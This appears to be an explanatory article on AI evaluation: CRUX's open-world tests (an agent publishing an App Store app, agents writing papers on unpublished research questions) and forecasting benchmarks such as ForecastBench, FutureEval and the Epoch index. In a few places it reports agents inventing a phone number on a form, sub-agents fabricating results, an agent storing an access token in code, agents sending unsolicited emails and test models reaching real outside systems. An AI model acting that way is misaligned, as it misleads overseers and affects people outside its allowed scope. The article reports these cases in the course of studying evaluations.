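An open-world evaluation may consist of only one run, but researchers read closely what the agent did in it. Vending-Bench, by contrast, needs many runs because luck has a large effect on any single result. Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project led from Princeton University, to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first, an agent published an app on Apple's App Store. CRUX then gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and the agents made little progress on either.

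### The case for open-world evaluation

Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their co-authors argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI can do. Developers may train on tasks similar to those in a benchmark, and the benchmark can reward the wrong behavior. A model that always guesses gets more multiple-choice medical questions right than one that admits uncertainty, but it is worse for a doctor choosing a treatment. Benchmarks also usually run in a sandbox, a closed test environment that leaves out many of the complications of real work.

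Benchmark scores can understate ability because each task gets only a small budget. An Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having Claude agents build a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. A benchmark of 100 tasks at that price would cost $2 million per model. Benchmarks also measure average performance, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want to know the best that agents can do with enough money and support. An ability that appears only under favorable conditions today may soon be cheap and common, so finding it early gives companies and governments time to prepare.

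They classify an evaluation by five criteria.

1. **Openness.** The agent works with live users, services or platforms instead of in a sandbox.
2. **Length.** The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
3. **Number of tasks.** There are few enough for researchers to examine each one closely.
4. **Human intervention.** People may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
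5. **Method.** The conclusions come mainly from reading the agent's logs, not from an average score.

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five. Project Vend's shop had real customers, while the compiler experiment ran in a sandbox, but both count as open-world evaluations.

When a small obstacle such as a CAPTCHA stops the agent, a person can step in so that the evaluator still sees how the agent handles the rest of the task. But help also makes it harder to tell how much the agent did alone, so the evaluator has to record when, why and how people stepped in. Reading the logs partly makes up for having so few runs. A run of several days produces only one success or failure, but its log may contain thousands of actions that show where the agent got stuck, how it recovered and whether it cut corners.

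Kapoor and colleagues accept that this method can't rank models. With one or two runs per model, the variation between runs may be larger than the difference between models.

### Publishing an app

The app experiment tested the parts of releasing software that involve little programming. The agent had to build a simple app, set up the certificates that Apple requires, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill out Apple's forms and pass its review. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. The team gave it a virtual Mac and email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50, and two practice runs exposed bugs in the setup.

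In 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted the app, for about $25. Apple approved it ten days later. In the meantime, the agent spent about $975 checking for a decision, bringing the total to about $1,000. Partway through, it began, unprompted, to hand the checks to sub-agents and keep shorter notes, and the running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

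People intervened five times. Four were to deal with Apple's requirements or a crash in the harness. The other was avoidable and happened because the agent couldn't find login details that the team had already given it.

The agent made a second error that nobody noticed until a review of the logs. When filling in Apple's form, it invented a phone number instead of asking the team for one. It knew that the team would count unnecessary requests for help, which may have encouraged this. Apple still approved the app, which also had a sound switch that did nothing and a store screenshot with obvious formatting errors. A record of only success or failure would not have shown any of these problems.

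One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. This result is poor evidence that a business could rely on the agent, but it is enough to justify a warning about spam. At $25 each, 1,000 submissions would cost $25,000 and, at a 5% success rate, put 50 apps in the store. The team told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it. Apple's reviewers raised no objections to the app, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could deal with a rejection.

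Agents with real accounts and internet access can also affect people and systems outside the test, which sandboxes exist to prevent. In AI Village, a project that sets agents real-world goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed a more serious problem. During tests, some of its models had entered real outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Evaluators therefore have to check what a model can actually reach, before and during the run, rather than rely on its instructions to keep the test contained. The CRUX team used a virtual machine, checked on the agent daily and kept the final decision to release the app, but the daily checks missed the invented phone number. Kapoor and colleagues now recommend adding an automated monitor that reviews each action as it happens.

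### Testing agents on unpublished research

In most tests of AI research, an agent tries to improve a fixed measure, such as how fast a model trains. A program can score the result, but the agent never has to choose a hypothesis or decide what evidence would settle a question. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review, but peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of getting in, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

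*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced an alternative called shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet and writes its own paper on it. The original authors then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

Using unpublished work prevents contamination, because the findings are neither in the model's training data nor on the web. This matters more here than in a sandbox, because an agent with internet access could find a published paper and copy its approach. The agent can still read earlier research, as the human authors did.

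The first results, in July 2026, covered two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The Personas paper examines whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. Its goal is a detector that raises an alarm when new data make such a model less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly. The detector has no access to the correct answers.

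For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credit for running the model, and separate credit for graphics processors. It could delegate work to sub-agents and get feedback from three outside AI reviewing tools and a sub-agent that saw only the finished paper. The team fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a rewrite because the first versions were almost unreadable, but it gave no help with the research itself.

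The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". In the Personas paper, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait partly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, thought this might be circular and found the choice of traits arbitrary.

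The agents did much better at the engineering. Without human help, they debugged crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of processor time. Nine of 11 co-authors surveyed before the runs had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, but none did. The reviewers also thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and each paper contained a minor finding that interested them.

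Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers more convincing. Sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. In one run, however, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository.

### Five ways the agents failed

Kapoor and Narayanan write in their AI as Normal Technology essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent over 100 hours analyzing the logs and identified five recurring failures.

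1. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires. They rejected promising ideas after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the weak negative results as substantial findings.
2. They didn't respond creatively to flaws in their research design. In 15 rounds of revision, the sub-agent that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
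3. They didn't abandon approaches that weren't working. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different one.
4. They had little sense of their resources. Both spent less than half of their API credit, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper.
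5. They drifted away from their instructions. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

The failures overlap, and the co-authors disagree about their cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or got stuck on their first conclusions.

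A bad harness could also have caused some of these problems. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The team therefore repeated the TabPFN experiment with a different model and harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent also made no novel contribution, reported a negative result and ran experiments that were too small. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. But it improved on the earlier run by finding a dataset that had changed naturally.

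The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw's bugs explain the main result. But it covered only one of the two questions, and Kirgis and colleagues report no score for it from the original authors. It is therefore better evidence about how agents fail than about how good their papers are. A better harness might still help. The team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve OpenClaw's setup using logs from pilot runs, but the model made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't fix the main problems.

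### Can two papers support the conclusion?

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. An agent that wrote acceptable papers 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of failing twice in a row. Before the runs, the median estimate among 12 co-authors was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a research digest, says this forecast held up. But the outcome barely tests the forecast, because if each paper had a 30% chance, both would fail about half the time.

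Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, but they have stronger evidence in that neither paper was close to acceptance and similar failures appeared in all five runs, including two pilots with the model's reasoning turned off. The pilots produced even worse papers, which the team didn't send to the reviewers. More reasoning improved the writing and the literature review but did not remove the main failures.

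The reviewers were also co-authors of the evaluation and knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor and that the original authors could judge them in more depth than an ordinary reviewer. They have also published the reviews so other experts can check them.

The AI reviewers provide some support, since they criticized many of the same faults. But the agents' own reviewer mostly gave a milder "weak reject", and it never saw a good paper, so nobody knows whether it could have recognized one. The human reviewers had no comparison paper either. An outside expert could grade the agent's paper and the original together without knowing which was which, which would reduce the bias and show how the original scores on the same scale.

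The human authors also had months to work and far more computing power than the agents. Kirgis and colleagues respond that they gave each agent only one question from the original paper, set the computing budget with its authors' advice, and saw much of that budget go unused. This is a good reason to doubt that a few more days would have helped. But no person attempted the same question in six days, so the scores compare the agents with a conference's standards, not with a researcher under the same conditions. The agents also had to submit a paper, even if an honest researcher would have reported that there was nothing worth publishing yet.

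### Judgment at every step

Shadow evaluations depend on judgment, from choosing the papers to reading the logs. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that Kapoor and Narayanan are known for a particular position in the debate about whether AI will soon improve itself explosively. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of the core team think such explosive improvement is unlikely, which could affect how the evaluations are designed and interpreted. In response, they worked with people who hold other views, recorded predictions in advance and published their disagreements. They also want "adversarial collaborators", researchers who expect different results, to help lead future experiments.

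Log reading is especially open to bias because people notice what they expect to find. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe software that makes log reading easier to check. They applied it to a run in which Claude Opus 4.7, an older model than the one in the graded runs, worked on the TabPFN question. A language model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs with a type of research activity, and the software linked each label to its place in the log.

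Only two outputs were mainly about forming hypotheses, compared with 56 that reflected on the work so far. Writing and self-review used about three quarters of the tokens, while coming up with solutions used about 0.2%. The software also checked the references against three public databases and couldn't confirm 18 of the agent's 46, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human paper. A reference missing from the databases isn't necessarily fake.

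This fits the earlier finding that agents spent their effort polishing weak ideas. But each output got only one main label, so the count would miss a hypothesis that the agent formed while doing something else. The labeling model was also Opus 4.7. It gave the same label in all five attempts for 82% of the outputs, so its labels were fairly repeatable, but Pilditch and colleagues would need labels from human experts to check whether they were correct. Several members of the team also worked on the shadow evaluations, so this isn't an independent replication.

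### What the results mean for faster AI research

If agents can do the engineering in a research project but not the open-ended parts, those parts limit how much faster the project gets. For example, if engineering takes half of a project's time and AI does it 100 times faster, the project still takes just over half as long as before. Kapoor and Narayanan use this reasoning to argue that automating easily checked work won't by itself lead to explosive progress.

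The experiment can't settle that question. Much of AI development may consist of improving measurable results, which agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that progress may not depend on the skills they tested. Newer models may also have improved at open-ended work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are several releases behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and METR's November results on designing evaluations showed recent models outperforming those from a year earlier.

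### Repeating the tests on later models

The team could give later models the same instructions, budgets and review form, and ask the same experts to grade the results. But the protection against contamination ends when the original paper comes out. The Personas paper is already public, so an agent with web access could now find its methods and results, along with the published reviews explaining what the earlier agent did wrong. The team has withheld the detailed TabPFN logs because that paper wasn't public when the CRUX results appeared. This keeps the research question from leaking but makes the team's interpretation of the run harder to check.

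Repeating the app experiment has a similar problem. Apple may change its rules, and the web now contains a detailed account of how an agent got through the process. If a later model needs no help, it may be more capable or may have found better instructions.

New unpublished papers would keep the research questions fresh, but some papers may be much harder than others. Running an older model on each new question would help show whether a better result came from a better agent or an easier question, though it would require a second run and another expert review. Experts could also compare the old and new agents' papers without knowing which model wrote each one.

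According to MINT Lab, CRUX had published two evaluations by July 30, 2026, and planned a new one every month or two. Kirgis and colleagues intended to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but were still seeking suitable access to Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They also invited researchers with unpublished papers to contribute questions, since each round uses some up.

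## Questions about the future: ForecastBench and FutureEval

CRUX's research questions are safe from contamination only until the original papers come out. Two older benchmarks deal with a similar problem by adding new questions regularly.

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming problems over time, so evaluators can test a model on problems published after its training data ends. If the model does much worse on these than on older problems, it probably saw some of the older ones in training. *LiveBench* (2024) covers mathematics, coding, reasoning, data analysis, language and instruction following. Its questions come from recent competitions, research papers and datasets, and each has an objective answer that software can check.

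LiveBench's maintainers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, according to *Position* (2026), so the whole test changes in about six months. To compare a new model with one from the previous year, evaluators therefore have to rerun the old model on the current questions.

New questions reduce contamination but don't rule it out. Karger, Bastani and colleagues point out in *ForecastBench* (2025) that estimates of when a model's training data ends can be wrong, and that later stages of training can add more recent facts. An agent with web access can also look up any published answer.

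Prospective tests avoid both problems. Some use questions whose answers haven't been published, like CRUX's research questions and the ten mathematics problems in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Others use questions about future events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month. No model can have memorized those answers because they don't exist yet.

### Scoring a probability

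Forecasters usually answer with a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and it rains, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it stays dry, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

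Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Answering 100% would raise the expected score to 0.30, and answering 50% would raise it to 0.25.

Even a forecaster who knew the exact chance of rain would average a score of 0.21 on days when that chance was 70%, and about 0.05 on days when it was 95%. A low score can therefore mean that the forecaster is good or that the questions were easy.

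This makes it hard to compare forecasters who answered in different months. Evaluators can't give a 2026 model the questions that people answered in 2024, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench and publishes 500 yes-or-no questions for it every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data series and fixed templates. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a 30-day period. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

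The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. They come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which already have a crowd forecast for each question. On a prediction market, the crowd forecast is the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 36 cents is roughly a 36% forecast.

The human baseline dates from July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters, people with consistently strong records in forecasting tournaments, and 500 members of the public. The two groups and the models of the time answered the same 200 questions. The Brier score was 0.096 for the superforecasters' median forecast, 0.121 for the public's, and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

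### Adjusting for difficulty

To compare later models with these people, the institute introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score on that question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain the method in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

Suppose one forecaster scores 0.08 on questions where the average score is 0.12, and another scores 0.06 on questions where the average is 0.08. The second has the lower, and therefore better, raw score. But the first beat the average by 0.04 and the second by 0.02, so the first did better relative to question difficulty. The benchmark then subtracts each margin from the average difficulty of all its questions. If that average is 0.10, the adjusted scores are 0.06 for the first forecaster and 0.08 for the second.

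If only weak models had answered an easy question, a plain average of their scores would make it look hard. For dataset questions, ForecastBench therefore uses a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect and estimates all the effects together. Like item response theory, this requires enough forecasters to answer both older and newer questions to connect the two. GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them depended entirely on other models that linked their question sets.

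The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score.

For market questions on the main leaderboard, difficulty is instead the market's Brier score, based on its price on the day forecasts are due. If the price is 70% and the event happens, the market scores 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04, or −0.05 after subtracting the difficulty. Anyone who submits that day's price gets zero. The institute chose this rule because entrants may search the web and could look up the price, so they should rank above the market only if they improve on it.

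### The Brier Index

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted these scores to a scale on which higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Perfect foresight gives an index of 100%, and always answering 50% gives an index of 50%. The index is not the share of questions that a forecaster got right. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) gives the example of someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't. This person is always on the right side of 50% but has an index of only 51%.

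The index is easier to read than the Brier score, but its values from different dates aren't comparable. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Their forecasts were two years old, and both their adjusted score and their 0.0173 lead over the market were unchanged. The index fell because the average difficulty of all market questions, which the benchmark adds back before taking the square root, had risen from about 0.056 to 0.077. Readers can compare forecasters' scores from the same day, but a model that scored 78 in August did better than one that scored 78 in April.

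### FutureEval's new human baseline each season

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids most of these adjustments by recruiting people again for each comparison. In the tournaments that its *FutureEval* (2026) describes, ten professional forecasters, known as Pros, answer some of the same new questions as the AI bots. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts.

In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked a team of the ten best bots based on their results on the other questions. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two teams on the shared 99. Because the bots were picked on separate questions, luck that helped a bot make the team doesn't raise the team's score in the comparison.

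The head-to-head score compares the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. If the Pros gave the correct outcome 80% and the bots gave it 65%, the bots score about −21. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
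|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The figures up to Q2 2025 appear in Metaculus' report on that season, which had 93 shared questions. The summer 2026 score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports that a gap of 0.26 points is far from significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies the approximate interval in the table.

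The drop from 20 points to almost nothing is much too large to be due to chance. But the summer result doesn't show that the teams are equal, because either could be several points better than the other. It also doesn't show that bots improved between spring and summer, since a one-point change is well within the noise.

Easier questions could explain part of the drop since 2025. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the score across questions was about 42 points in Q2 2025 but only 18 in spring 2026. The bots may have moved closer to the Pros, or the spring questions may have given forecasters less to disagree about. Metaculus can partly check this because it runs its own bots with nearly the same prompt each season. Its bot based on OpenAI's o3 finished second in Q2 2025 but outside the top 20 in spring 2026, so the competing bots had improved.

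Individual results still favor people. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten.

The choice of human baseline also changes how good a bot looks. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' bots ranked 33rd of 1,130 people, in the top 3%, in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

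### Likely parity with superforecasters

On ForecastBench, the best model has been catching up with the superforecasters since 2024. The scores below are Brier scores, adjusted for difficulty except in the first row, where everyone answered the same questions.

| Date of results | Superforecasters | Best model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
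| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.017 |

In October 2025 the institute extrapolated this trend and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026. In March it moved the date to May 2027. Both projections had 95% intervals about two years wide.

On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably already caught up with superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, from Cassi AI, was not significantly different from the superforecasters overall (p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were not significantly different either (p = 0.14 to 0.16). Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

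Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The result therefore applies to models with a purpose-built harness, not to a model on its own.

A high p-value means that the data are compatible with equal skill but doesn't prove it. The same result could occur if the superforecasters were somewhat better but the test had too few questions to detect the difference. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August. The institute cautions that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It says the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

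### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, thinks these caveats undermine the announcement. Its *Not So Fast* compares ForecastBench to a race that one side left two years ago, while AI developers continue to improve their entries. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and follow the news.

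The point about teams is only partly right. Karger and colleagues describe a nine-day study in which participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts from about halfway through. But each question had only eight forecasters on average, and some had as few as three, whereas Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16.

The baseline also has an advantage because it is the median of a group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than any one member's, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post pointed out. A single model has to beat the group, although Cassi's system also combines several forecasts.

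The age of the baseline matters for market questions even though the adjustment is simple. The superforecasters beat market prices from 2024, and Cassi beat later ones. Cassi's lead understates its skill if markets have become more accurate since 2024, and overstates it if they have become less accurate. The scores alone can't show which is true, because a market's Brier score depends on both its accuracy and how predictable the events were.

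Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also argues that AI has a natural advantage on dataset questions, which have plenty of past data. The templates are now public too, so developers can practice on questions of the same form. The answers can't leak, but Kapoor and colleagues' warning about training on similar tasks still applies.

The institute agrees that market questions are in some ways a better test of human-like judgment, which is why it emphasized Cassi's lead on them. Good Judgment replies that many market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, and they often want a full range of outcomes instead of a yes or no.

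Another objection is that AI developers get many attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant in one of the institute's surveys who expected that some system would eventually beat the human score by chance.

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Three of them had fallen below the superforecasters by mid-April, but 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters by July. That is hard to attribute to a few lucky systems, although the 17 results aren't independent of each other, because the entries forecast many of the same events and some come from the same developer.

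### Beating the price in the prompt

Answers to forecasting questions can't leak because they don't exist yet, but a market price is a good substitute, and ForecastBench includes one in the prompt for its market questions. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that several models mostly copied this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and it ranked first on the market questions, ahead of newer models. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement had no information on whether the top systems were also copying prices.

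Dominus used more than 400,000 forecasts on resolved market questions, as of August 11, to test whether each of 527 entries was more or less accurate than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Cassi beat the market's Brier score by an average of 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Both results would be significant if they were the only ones tested. Dominus considers it fair to treat them as if they were, because other people had singled out these two beforehand. This argument is sound for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it ranked so high on many of the same questions.

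The test is also stricter than it may appear, because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the price in the prompt was ten days older. The older price was less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.077. An entrant could therefore improve on the price in the prompt and still fail the test.

Dominus calculates that copying the older price given in the prompt would have produced a Brier Index of about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6, so both did better than copying the price, but about three quarters of the leaderboard entries did not.

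Most of the weaker systems depend heavily on the price. ForecastBench's own basic models had a median index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. Their median rose to 68.1 when they were given the price, but they would have done better by copying the price exactly.

The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. The July result on market questions therefore compares how much Cassi and the superforecasters added to a crowd forecast that was already good. It is much weaker evidence of how well either would forecast an event that no market covers. Dominus disputes only how other people have used the institute's claim, not the claim itself.

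According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions and found it about as accurate as the market. The system relied heavily on market-based trackers, according to its explanations. A company that already has a market price would gain little from such a system. For an unusual question with no market price, a company would need to know how accurate the system is without one.

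### Waiting for a new round

The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for fall 2026, with updated dataset questions and some questions that ask for a range of values. No results from that round had appeared by early December. Good Judgment argues that forecasts from another one-off round would also become outdated. It wants a continuing competition in which people can update their forecasts and decision-makers suggest the questions.

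FutureEval already provides part of this, since its human baseline is new each season. Good Judgment cited the Pros' record there as evidence that people were still ahead "by a large margin". The margin was large in 2025, but in spring 2026 it was 1.25 points and not significant.

FutureEval therefore supports the institute's conclusion without relying on forecasts from 2024, and its Pros are a different group from the superforecasters. Both benchmarks favor questions that have clear answers and resolve within months. On such questions, the best AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters, but neither benchmark shows that they are ahead. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reaches a similar view, having argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. De Neufville now works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots.

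### What it costs to wait for the answer

ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a new entry to its main leaderboard because earlier scores are too unstable. GPT-5 entered on August 31, 2025, and was due to appear on October 20. FutureEval's summer results came out on December 1, when several newer models were already available. Questions about the next decade will take far longer to resolve, so current scores mostly reflect short-term forecasting.

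The original version of ForecastBench shortened the wait by scoring unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast. This gives a provisional result within days, but it rewards agreeing with the crowd. A forecaster who was right when the crowd was wrong would score poorly until the question resolved.

The delay also makes it hard to improve a system. FutureSearch (2026), whose bot was leading the summer tournament at the time, calls live rankings "the slowest feedback loop in AI". The company develops its bot mostly on questions that have already resolved and uses the live tournaments as the final test. Testing on past events is faster, but a web search may reveal the outcome, which brings back the contamination that prospective tests are meant to avoid. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal method as asking about the future and waiting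 for events to resolve.

Related events reduce how much evidence a set of questions provides. If *n* results have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as this number of independent results:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of only 0.05 between questions, 100 questions provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. The problem is worse for ForecastBench's dataset questions, because one question can have eight resolution dates. If riots in a country increase and stay high, the forecasts for a week, a month and three months may all be right or all be wrong.

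Elections have the same problem. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket across 16 US races. Alaska was still undecided at the time. If the other candidate won there, the superforecasters' score would rise to 0.108, a larger change than the gap between the two reported scores. A national swing toward one party could also have helped the same side in many races at once.

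Differences in predictability are harder to correct. A forecaster who expects little to change will do well in a quiet year, but doing well in a crisis depends on noticing quickly that the old pattern has broken. Subtracting an average difficulty can't correct for this, because the two periods test different skills. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. The typical forecaster therefore looks better relative to the market on hard questions. Adjusting for the mix of questions barely changed the superforecasters' result, but it could matter more for other entries.

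The usual way to check whether a test has become harder is to run an old model on new questions, but this works poorly for forecasting. If a model's training data ends in 2024, its information about current events becomes more outdated over time, so its forecasts may get worse even if the questions don't get harder. ForecastBench therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty more than a year after its training data ends. As a result, no single model can be used to compare the 2024 human baseline with the newest entries.

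The best possible score is also unknown. Even a perfect forecaster can't reach a Brier score of zero on events that are partly random, and nobody knows how random next year's events will be. If the top systems stop improving, evaluators won't be able to tell from the scores alone whether better forecasts are still possible.

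## Joining old and new benchmarks on one scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

When a benchmark saturates, the record of progress based on it usually ends too. No single benchmark covers the whole range of model capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

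The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks on one scale to cover more than a single benchmark can. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks using a method based on the one in the Rosetta Stone paper. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper and supplied two of its authors, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

### How two tests come to share a scale

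Linking means placing scores from different tests on one scale. Schools need it because they can't ask the same questions every year. Suppose one class averages 70% on test A and another averages 60% on test B. Test B may be harder or the second class may be weaker, and we can't tell which from the averages.

Some overlap between the tests or the classes can settle the question. If both tests include the same 20 questions and the classes do equally well on those, they are about equally able and the rest of test B is harder. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of schoolchildren, repeats some of its questions in successive assessments for this purpose. Alternatively, some students can take both tests. If they average 70% on A and 60% on B, the ten-point difference comes from the tests.

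Either way, the overlap has to be comparable across both tests. If the shared questions leak before the second class sees them, that class will look more able than it is, and test B will look harder than it is.

Testing specialists usually keep the word "equating" for tests built to the same specification, such as two versions of one exam, whose scores are interchangeable. "Linking" is a looser term that also covers tests of different things. The index can only link its benchmarks, because they measure different skills, such as coding and physics.

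AI benchmarks rarely share questions, but many models take several benchmarks. The index therefore relies on shared test-takers.

### One curve for each benchmark

The index predicts a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

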